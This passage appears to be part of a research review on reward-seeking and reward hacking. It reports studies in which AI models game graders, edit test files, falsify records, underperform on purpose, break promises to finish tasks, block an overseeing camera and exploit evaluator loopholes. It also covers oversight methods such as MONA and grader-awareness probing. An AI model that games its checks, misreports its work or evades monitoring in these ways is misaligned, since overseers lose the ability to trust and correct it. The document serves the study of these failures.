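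More reasoning about reward didn't always change what the model did. In a test where it could give a safety board false answers about its interest in power, its reasoning covered a growing range of ideas about what might earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also report that observed successful reward hacking stayed very rare in all the training environments. Unless a lot of reward hacking went unnoticed, o3 probably didn't learn to think about graders mainly by cheating them. Working out what a grader will reward can also help a model earn reward by doing the task well.

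The released version of o3, which did have safety training, gave mixed results:

| Test | Metagaming, last checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, last checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

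OpenAI could not yet tell whether the sharp fall in the first row meant that the model had come to behave well for better reasons or had only stopped writing this reasoning down. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies and about 0.01% of sampled conversations from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent.

A critic who read the published transcripts objected that the concept depends on what the prompt's author wanted, which the model must infer from the text alone. One author may regard grading as an obvious part of a task, while another may think the model shouldn't consider it. In one transcript, o3 had to say whether a quoted exam question was part of a process by which developers oversee its behaviour. It tried to remember which dataset the question came from and what the dataset's creators had meant. The critic found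 the wording just as confusing and had to look up the dataset to find the expected answer. One of the researchers replied that the transcript was not typical and was included to show how tangled this reasoning can become.

The objection is reasonable for that transcript, where thinking about the examiner was the natural way to interpret the question. It is weaker when a model looks for a grading program that nobody mentioned. Confusing prompts also don't explain the growth, because the researchers gave the same tests to earlier and later checkpoints. But the dispute shows how hard it is to infer a motive from reasoning, especially when the reasoning is as garbled as o3's often was.

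### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A better test is to change what a model believes its grader wants and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark and colleagues ran this test at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

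Their method is similar to the revaluation test with the moved cheese. When the grader's preference changes, a model that writes code in a certain style out of habit should keep that style, while a reward-seeking model should switch.

The simplest way to change a model's belief would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a model may not believe the statement or may recognise it as a test. One model in the team's trials sided with the user because it thought graders would reward that, so a reward-seeker produced the answer of a well-behaved model. The researchers therefore changed the belief through training, in four steps:

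1. They described a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader prefers *list comprehensions*, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. A second description reversed the two preferences.
2. A language model expanded each description into thousands of articles, memos and transcripts, about 4,600 documents for the grader and the same number for the users.
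3. They trained one copy of the model under study on the first collection and another copy on the second.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning any of these preferences, and counted how often each copy used list comprehensions.

The documents never described how AI models behave, because a model could then have copied the behaviour without caring about the grader. The team also chose style questions with no right answer, testing single versus double quotation marks and code that handles errors smoothly versus code that stops at the first error, as well as list comprehensions.

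The documents must give the two parties opposing preferences. In early trials they gave only one party's preference, and the method failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required list comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must want to obey the law, and used them. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to help its users might adopt the grader's style because it assumes that users like it too. Stating that users want the opposite removes this reason.

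### The formula and its validation

Let f be a feature of the code, such as list comprehensions, and ¬f its alternative. G is the grader and D is the party with the opposite preference. R(G_f, D_¬f) is the share of programs with feature f from the copy that believes the grader wants f and the other party doesn't. The *rate gap* is

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean that the other party influences the model more than the grader does. A gap of zero can mean that neither influences the model, or that both influence it equally.

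Percentages are awkward to compare near 0 and 100, where there is little room left to move. The researchers therefore also calculate the gap in log odds:

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f)

Here logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). In the example, Δ_f is 2.20 − (−1.39), or about 3.6. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as much as a rise from 95% to 98%. Because the logit of 0% or 100% is infinite, the team adds one imaginary program with the feature and one without it before calculating each rate.

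To test the method on models with known targets, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. One was trained to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the correct party every time. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour when users wanted the opposite.

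The method did less well with the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this more to the model than to the measurement, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new preference least well of the three. It had still shifted towards users compared with the original. The method is therefore more convincing for comparing two stages of one model than for ranking a single model's preferences. The three versions had also learned their preferences from a fairly small set of examples, so they may not resemble a model that came to seek reward through long reinforcement learning.

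### Growth during o3's training

The main experiment applied the method to four checkpoints from reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. The metagaming study used the same kind of training. For each checkpoint, the team trained 36 copies, covering every pair of parties, every style feature and both directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. In ten of these, the model also faced a decision, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers measured only the style of its code.

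Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour rose between the first and last checkpoints, whether the grader was set against the users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise in the grader's favour was clear on the short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise, but uncertain on some others.

Later checkpoints might have absorbed the documents better, or remembered them more often because they reasoned for longer. Højmark and colleagues tested these explanations and found that they did not account for the result. The small changes in the other gaps are also evidence against them, though not conclusive, because if a model gave users and leadership equal weight, the two would cancel out however well it remembered the documents.

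A second experiment tested honesty instead of style. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other version swaps these preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log odds |
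|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

In the first column, the documents said that the company's leaders regarded broken promises as unacceptable, but the late checkpoint still broke its promise in 87% of about 300 trials. It had done so about as often before it read any documents, which suggests that it already behaved as if graders cared most about finished tasks. In the other condition, where the grader supposedly valued honesty and the leaders supposedly wanted the task done, it broke its promise in only 9% of trials. The task about falsifying records showed the same pattern, with a small gap between the conditions at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

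These percentages come from checkpoints that preceded o3's safety training, so they don't describe the o3 that the public used. They also come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. On the early checkpoint, training on either version of the documents made promise-breaking much rarer, probably because all the documents discussed honesty. The difference between the two copies' rates is more reliable than either rate alone.

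The method also can't show why a model follows its grader. A model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it in order to avoid retraining would both switch styles when the grader's preference changed. In terms of the behavioural selection model, the results are evidence against a mixture of fixed habits, but they don't distinguish reward-seeking from scheming. They also don't show that the model compares possible futures by their expected reward, because a learned heuristic such as "write what graders like" would produce the same gap.

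### Models trained to game tests

A model might learn one trick for passing tests without learning to seek graders' approval in general. To test this, Højmark and colleagues applied their method to two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. If they had learned only this trick, a grader's preference for list comprehensions should have had no particular effect on their behaviour.

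After this training, gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader far more strongly. On short Python tasks, its average gap in the grader's favour for list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other model, a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, changed much less, with its gap rising from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster. The documents were also about OpenAI's grader and leadership, so they may have had less effect on a model from another company.

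The documents never mentioned editing tests, so training on one kind of gaming apparently produced a broader concern with what graders want. At least for gpt-oss-120b, this is the generalisation that Christiano and Finnveden expected in reply to Turner's first essay. But the increase from 33 to 86 was for one feature of style in one set of tasks. Across the wider set, the models trained on gaming generally favoured the grader more than the original models did, with some exceptions for Kimi on the promise task.

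### Grader awareness inside Claude

Anthropic has looked for beliefs about graders in its models' activations, which can contain information missing from the models' written reasoning. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

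*System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) examines the matter in more detail, using a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released. The researchers mainly used a *natural language autoencoder*, which translates a network's activations into words, on 50 random tokens from each training transcript. They distinguished "nominal" awareness, in which the model only represents that a grader exists, from "exploitative" awareness, in which it considers how the grader will react to its actions. Because these translations can be wrong, they checked the results with probes.

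Most of the awareness was nominal. Exploitative awareness occurred almost only in coding environments that Anthropic had already classified as high-risk for grader exploitation. Both kinds became more common in these environments during training, although nominal awareness grew more.

To test whether this awareness influenced behaviour, the researchers steered the model's activations away from it, much as Sandmann and colleagues steered a chess network away from caution. The model then flagged minor decisions as judgement calls less often, and it less often drew attention to its own good conduct or announced that it was following instructions. Its reward for its behaviour in these environments also fell, but the content of its solutions changed little.

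The model's representation of a grader therefore helped cause some of the behaviour that earned reward, but mostly superficial behaviour. Anthropic found no serious increase in misalignment when it suppressed grader awareness. It did not strengthen that awareness to see whether the model would exploit its tasks more, which would test the danger more directly.

Grader awareness was low in transcripts of real work inside the company, so the model can apparently tell much of its training from ordinary use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's activations largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this has affected its behaviour only modestly so far. When the researchers rewrote the Mythos model's training prompts to resemble real work, the three habits became rarer, but grader awareness fell only modestly. The original prompts must therefore also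 have contributed to the habits in some way other than by raising grader awareness.

The critic of the metagaming study accepts that models adapt to what they believe graders want, but thinks that many of their annoying habits in everyday use are fixed reflexes. Claude Fable 5 can explain why a user dislikes one of its mannerisms and then repeat it. A model pursuing the user's approval would stop, just as a goal-directed rat stops pressing the lever for food it no longer wants. This is only one person's experience, but it fits the finding that grader awareness depends on the setting. The same model could seek reward in a programming exercise that resembles its training and act largely from habit in a conversation. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something that can vary with the kind of input.

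### What happens to Turner's predictions

None of these results meets Turner's conditions, because none of the experiments offered the model a way to get reward without completing the task. The 70% threshold doesn't apply to the 87% rate of broken promises, which measures a different choice. The late o3 checkpoint gave up honesty to finish the task, and finishing the task was also what the grader supposedly rewarded. In the experiments on coding style, the model could complete the task whichever style it chose.

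*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* tested the third condition, interference with the reward signal. The model interfered in 0.14% of trials, after training that deliberately rewarded milder gaming. This result therefore does not refute either of Turner's predictions.

They hold partly because their conditions exclude the kind of reward optimisation that Turner had said nobody knew how to test. In a later essay, Turner recognises that an agent can optimise reward without tampering, by choosing actions because they bring reward. Højmark and colleagues provide the first substantial evidence about this possibility. Their results make it hard to maintain that reinforcement learning leaves language models with only habits that happened to earn reward. What o3 believed about its grader influenced its choices more as training continued, even against its developers' stated wishes.

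Turner's revised argument also implies roughly this for a model that already understands reward when training begins. It remains uncertain whether such a model would give up the task for a higher score.

Researchers could test this with the same method, by teaching one copy of a model that the grader gives full marks only to a blank answer and another copy that it gives full marks only to a working program. Users would want a working program in both cases. If the first copy handed in blank answers and the second handed in working programs, the model would fit Turner's 2022 definition of a reward optimiser. To test the stricter prediction, researchers could use what Redwood Research calls an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer a model control over its own training in an isolated environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The result would be informative only if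 the model believed the offer.

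## Search and training against a flawed score

Developers usually can't compute how good an answer is, so they optimise a *proxy score* instead. A common choice is the output of a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, whether or not the language model pursues reward. Developers can maximise the score by searching through answers or by training the language model, and the same scoring error has different consequences in each case.

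### Keeping the best of n answers

The simplest search is *best-of-n sampling*. The language model writes n answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Unlike tree search, this method compares only finished answers.

Researchers measure how far this moves the output from the original model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Here it is the logarithm of the factor by which selection changes an answer's probability, averaged over the answers the user gets. If no two answers tie, it equals

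KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from u, the share of the model's possible answers that score lower than a given answer. Selection multiplies that answer's probability by n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. Over the selected answers, log u averages −1/n, so the log of this multiplier averages log n − (n − 1)/n, which is the divergence. For n = 16, it is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For n = 64, it is only 3.17 nats.

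Choosing the answer with the highest score favours answers that the scorer overrates. Suppose each score is the sum of an answer's quality and an error, which vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 answers will typically score about 2.5 points above the average, with half of that coming from quality and half from error, even though the errors average zero across all answers. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

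Errors like these waste half of the apparent gain, but a larger n still produces better answers. If the reward model makes a rare, large error, a larger n can produce worse answers. Suppose 69% of a model's answers are mediocre, with a quality of 4, and 30% are good, with a quality of 8. The reward model scores both kinds correctly. The remaining 1% are made up and worthless, with a quality of 0, but they sound so confident that the reward model gives them 10.

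| Answers sampled | Average score of the selected answer | Average quality | Chance that it is an invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.26 | 5.16 | 1% |
| 8 | 7.95 | 7.18 | 8% |
| 16 | 8.29 | 6.80 | 15% |
| 64 | 8.95 | 4.20 | 47% |
| 256 | 9.85 | 0.61 | 92% |

The score keeps rising as the number of answers grows, but quality peaks at eight. The answer selected from 256 is much worse than a single answer produced without selection.

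### The first measured curves

*Goodhart's law* is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Testing it on language models with human judges would take a very large number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose preferences they treated as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

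The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted its gain over the original model:

Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α sets the initial benefit, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n reaches its peak gain of 1 at d = 2 (4 nats), which takes about 150 answers. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4 (16 nats), which would take about 24 million answers.

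Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence from the original model than best-of-n did, both to improve the answers and to over-optimise them. Best-of-n stays close to what the original model writes, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the previous one, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. The results were more alike at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning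 started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but it reached a higher peak gold score.

They also tried penalising the language model for diverging from the original model. At a given divergence, the penalty did not improve the gold score, so it worked much like stopping training early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to optimisation producing answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Ordinary random error can't explain the fall, because it only makes the real gain smaller than the gain in the proxy's score. The experiment leaves out any difference between the gold scorer and what people want. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately,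 and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

### When quality falls

Later studies found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that accuracy on GSM8K rises and then falls as n grows with several reward models.

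True reward does not always fall, however. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, as n grows, the expected true reward changes direction at most once, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the theorem "inevitability of reward hacking", but it rules out curves with several peaks, and a single peak is much easier to find.

Developers can look for the peak if they have some true scores, perhaps from a better but slower grader. Khalaf and colleagues also studied a softer selection rule that picks each answer with probability proportional to e^(λ × its score). With λ = 0.5, an answer that scores 2 points higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be picked. The rule becomes ordinary best-of-n when λ is very large and ignores the scores when λ = 0.

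One test used a proxy that was deliberately made wrong for the top 5% of scores among 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more samples, soft selection with the best λ gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. If a proxy always favours worse answers, the best λ is 0.

A soft selection setting that works everywhere may be hard to find. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies soft selection to models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Better settings raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but no setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of scoring error.

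### A geometric explanation

Quality can also fall when the proxy has no hidden flaw that appears only in unfamiliar cases. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain how in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list of discounted counts of how often the policy takes each action in each state. The policy's expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state.

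The possible lists form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never choose at random. A reward function is a direction in this space. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, moving towards higher proxy reward at first increases the true reward too. When the policy reaches a face of the polytope, it can't continue in the same direction and has to slide along the face, which may lower the true reward.

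For example, a cleaning robot could sweep up dirt, push it under a rug or wait. The true rewards for these actions are 3, 1 and 0. Rewards based on a camera that sees only the floor are 2, 3 and 0, because hiding dirt clears the floor faster than sweeping it up. With a discount rate of 0.9, the discounted counts of the three actions always add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The polytope of possible counts is therefore a triangle, and the two rewards, projected onto its plane, point 60° apart.

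| Stage of optimisation | Sweeps | Hides | Waits | Camera's return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| Robot stops waiting | 4 | 6 | 0 | 26 | 18 |
| Camera's return at its maximum | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

At first, the robot raises the camera's return fastest by waiting less, sweeping a little more and hiding much more, which is an improvement by either measure. Once the robot never waits, it can raise the camera's return further only by hiding dirt that it would otherwise have swept. The camera's rewards are equally wrong in both stages, but raising the return requires this harmful trade only in the second.

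Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from this picture. Developers set an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards, then stop training when the proxy's return rises more slowly, per unit of distance through the polytope, than sin θ times its maximum rate. In the example, the camera's return rises at a rate of 2.16 until the robot stops waiting and at 0.71 after that. With θ = 60° the threshold is 1.87, so training stops at a true return of 18. If the developers wrongly believed that the angle was at most 15°, the threshold would be 0.56, which is below 0.71, so training would continue until the robot hid everything.

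Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of small artificial environments, rewards and training settings. In 19.3% of them, the true reward rose and then fell. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to stop as soon as any true reward within the assumed angle of the proxy might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

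### The same proxies under search and training

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, applied best-of-n and reinforcement learning to the same flawed proxies. Their language models and proxies had 1 to 2 billion parameters and came from several families, including Qwen and Llama. Two larger reward models together supplied the gold score. Best-of-n chose from up to 256 answers, and reinforcement learning ran for 600 steps with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

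They measured how much of the proxy's gain the gold score failed to confirm:

unbacked share = 1 − (gain in gold score / gain in proxy score)

If the proxy score rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold score by 1, the unbacked share is 50%. At the end of reinforcement learning, this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the language model and proxy. It grew during training. In one run with a Qwen model and a Qwen proxy, it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600.

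The gold score levelled off, falling at most 0.1 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the drift penalty, and the fall was larger in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty. Under best-of-n with up to 256 answers, the gold score did not rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues' curves therefore don't describe every reward model over the range that developers would use.

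At an equal divergence of 4 nats from the original model, reinforcement learning was not clearly worse than best-of-n search, and its unbacked share was lower in three of the four pairs. But best-of-n reached little more than 4 nats, while reinforcement learning ended between 112 and 261 nats. Best-of-n would need roughly 10^49 answers to reach 112 nats.

As training continued, the language models increasingly learned what their particular proxy overvalued. The Qwen proxy overvalued formatting, which came to account for 35% of the Qwen model's unbacked gain under reinforcement learning. Best-of-n with the same proxy showed no such effect. The Llama proxy overvalued displays of diligence, such as lists of resources, and a Qwen model trained against it went from writing 218 tokens per answer to 847.

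Wang and colleagues tested for invention by asking about 300 made-up things, including studies, laws and novels. They also asked ordinary factual questions.

| Language model | Proxy used in training | Invented details about things that don't exist | Gave no answer to ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | None | 95% | 21% |
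| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

The models invented details most of the time even before reinforcement learning, so training against the Qwen proxy strengthened an existing tendency. Training against the Llama proxy did not make the models honest either. They mostly explained how to look up an answer without giving one, and the Llama model trained this way answered only 2% of the ordinary questions correctly, down from 35%. These are small models, but both failures follow from proxies that reward how an answer looks without checking its facts.

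Better proxies, trained on 80,000 comparisons instead of 5,000, reduced the unbacked share with best-of-64 from 42% to 17%. Random checks by the gold scorer during training also helped, if they were frequent enough. When the model was trained without checks, outside judges preferred its answers to the original model's in 67% of comparisons. Checking 20% of answers with a mild penalty raised this to 71%, while checking 2% with a penalty ten times as large left it at 67%.

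Using the lower of two proxies' scores reduced it to 61%. In Chang and colleagues' robot experiments, taking the lowest of ten values mostly made search more reliable, but here both proxies had the same weakness, since neither could verify facts.

Training also fails to make up for a score that leaves out a safety rule. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested this in small grid games. The agent saw one reward, while the researchers kept a second, hidden score for safe behaviour. In models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, reinforcement learning on the visible reward widened the gap between the two scores. The models found a strategy that scored well early on, and they stopped exploring before they found the safe one. Larger models and prompts that encouraged exploration did not solve the problem.

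### Programs that exploited their evaluator

Search can also exploit a score computed by ordinary code. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for programs by having a language model write modified versions of earlier ones. An evaluator runs and scores each program, and the better ones become the starting points for the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It improved on the best known solutions to several, but the researchers also describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which it exploited loopholes in the evaluator.

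Their first problem was to find a function that makes a certain ratio of integrals as large as possible. Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411. The evaluator estimated the integrals by adding up the function's values at a limited number of points, so the estimates could be badly wrong if the function changed sharply between them. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that exploited this and got an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues said they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, which had worked on similar problems.

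They found a related weakness in evaluators that checked a function only at selected points, although it had to be positive everywhere. For another problem, they compared a fast evaluator that used rounded numbers with a slower one that used exact fractions. Exact checking closes such loopholes but leaves time to test fewer candidates.

Other researchers who used program search report similar exploits:

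- *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran over 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. One of them found that a program had created its own type of list and changed what "length" meant. A second AI system checked each experiment for known loopholes before it started, but new exploits remained common.
- *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a search for a program to balance the work among a model's "experts", the parts of its network that handle different inputs. One program achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of them. Exploits were more frequent and subtler when the language model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits.
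- *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that choose which parts of a text a language model keeps in memory. One program ignored the memory limit, and the evaluator didn't check how many items it had kept. In another run, the search changed code that should have stayed fixed, so the researchers discarded the result and reported an earlier program.
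- *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports apparently perfect scores that came from weak tests or a defect in the scoring.

We can't estimate from these accounts how often program search exploits its evaluator. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 firsthand stories of surprising AI behaviour, but researchers are more likely to report an ingenious exploit than an uneventful run. The accounts do show that an evaluator can be exploited even if it contains no neural network. A language model can also draw on many programming tricks, so the search can find loopholes that random changes to a program would rarely reach.

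### Where the flaw ends up

Like the maze robot that plans its route, best-of-n can find a new flaw in the score on an unfamiliar question, and it responds as soon as developers correct the score. It leaves the language model's weights unchanged, whereas training builds the effect of the flaw into them, so the flaw can influence every later answer.

The ideal solution to training with a drift penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(λ × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A weaker penalty means a larger λ. In the example with the confident inventions, λ = 2 raises their share of the model's answers from 1% to about 65%. Best-of-n reaches the same share with 103 samples per question, whereas the trained model needs only one sample and continues to invent things after the developers have fixed or removed the reward model.

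A learned flaw can also spread to new kinds of question. Few of Wang and colleagues' training questions were about things that don't exist, yet training changed how often the models invented details about such things. Best-of-n with the same proxy could also have selected answers with invented details, but only while the proxy was in use.

Program search is an intermediate case because the language model that proposes the programs doesn't change, but the search builds on its own earlier results. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single program with a falsely high score can become the parent of most later ones and make the rest of the search useless. To prevent this, it uses a second AI agent to inspect each program that passes evaluation and bars any exploits from becoming parents.

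Search and training are no longer separate if developers distil best-of-n into the language model by training it to imitate its own selected answers. As with AlphaZero's policy network, the model can then learn to exploit, without search, a flaw that the search had exploited.

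## Where dangerous optimisation can arise

A cleaning robot might hide dirt from its camera from a learned habit, or because it worked out the strategy during the task. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but a remedy for one cause may have no effect on the other. The optimisation behind such behaviour can happen in four parts of an AI system, and a single system can contain all four.

| Place | What it optimises | How the robot comes to hide dirt | Main safeguards |
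|---|---|---|---|
| Training process | Average reward during training | Hiding dirt earned reward and became a habit | Reward steps that an overseer approves of |
| Planner learned inside the network | A goal that formed during training | The network plans to get dirt under something | Vary the training and inspect the network |
| Explicit search | The score its programmers gave it | The search finds that hiding dirt scores highest | Protect the score and limit the search |
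| Written reasoning | A goal in the prompt or in the model's own text | The model writes that the owner checks only the camera | Check plans before the agent acts on them |

### Foresight that comes from training

Because reward strengthens all the actions that led up to it, a robot can learn to act as if it were planning ahead, without predicting anything. If it accidentally bumps the rug towards a dusty corner and is then rewarded for hiding the dirt there, both actions become more likely. After enough repetitions, it moves the rug and then hides the dirt.

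Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this a *multi-step reward hack*: an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are necessary for the high return and neither is enough alone. Such hacks are hard to spot because each step can look innocent, and an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the incentive that training gives for them. Ordinary training favours the action with the highest

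reward now + expected later rewards

while MONA favours the action with the highest

reward now + overseer's approval now

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. It must not depend on what the action led to, because the overseer would then approve successful hacks too.

In one of their experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. The tests earned reward for being correct, but not for covering the task well. With some invented numbers, the incentives look like this:

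| Tests | Reward for tests | Later reward for program | Total in ordinary training | Approval | Total for writing tests under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Ordinary training taught the model to write trivial tests, such as a set in which every test had the same correct answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward, but its programs did much better on those tests.

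In another experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent in a small grid was meant to score once, with one box. It could score twice if it first used another box to block the camera watching it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, and adds runs in which trained classifiers supplied the approval.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
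|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath attributes its failures to this. The agent rarely completed the task, so its results provide little evidence about whether a learned overseer would prevent a skilled agent from reward hacking. That question matters because exact approval is available only in toy problems. Farquhar and colleagues found that noisy approval can still work well, but that multi-step hacking can return if the approval depends on outcomes.

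The MONA paper also proves that the method gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its present action, so MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks such as flattery. It also doesn't remove a tendency to cheat that the model acquired elsewhere.

The drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise as good. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore intend MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. They don't recommend it for today's systems, where they consider the risks still limited.

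### Planners with goals of their own

Training can also produce a network that plans, as it did in Sokoban. Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which introduced the term "mesa-optimiser".

"Risks from Learned Optimization" suggests that internal search is useful when situations vary too much for a network to rely on stored answers. A network trained on a few mazes can memorise the routes, but one trained on millions would need an enormous collection of rules. A single procedure for finding routes would work in all of them. Training that favours compact solutions therefore favours search, provided the network is large enough to contain it and small changes to the weights can lead there. Search is less likely to develop when the network is under pressure to answer quickly. It is also less likely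 when programmers have already supplied a search procedure, because the network then gains less from developing another.

The planner's goal may differ from the reward for the same reason that the CoinRun agent learned to go right. When two goals fit the training equally well, the network may acquire whichever is easier to learn or to calculate. Hubinger and colleagues imagined a robot whose goal is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner. In training, the best source of dust is the floor, so the robot cleans well. In its new home, it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil.

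*Risks from Learned Optimization* distinguished *outer alignment*, in which the reward matches what people want, from *inner alignment*, in which the network's own goal matches the reward. Better dirt sensors would improve the vacuuming robot's outer alignment, but the robot would still seek dust. To correct this, developers can train it in homes with potted plants, much as moving the coin in a few training levels largely corrected the CoinRun agent. This works only for differences between training and use that developers think of or that varied training happens to include.

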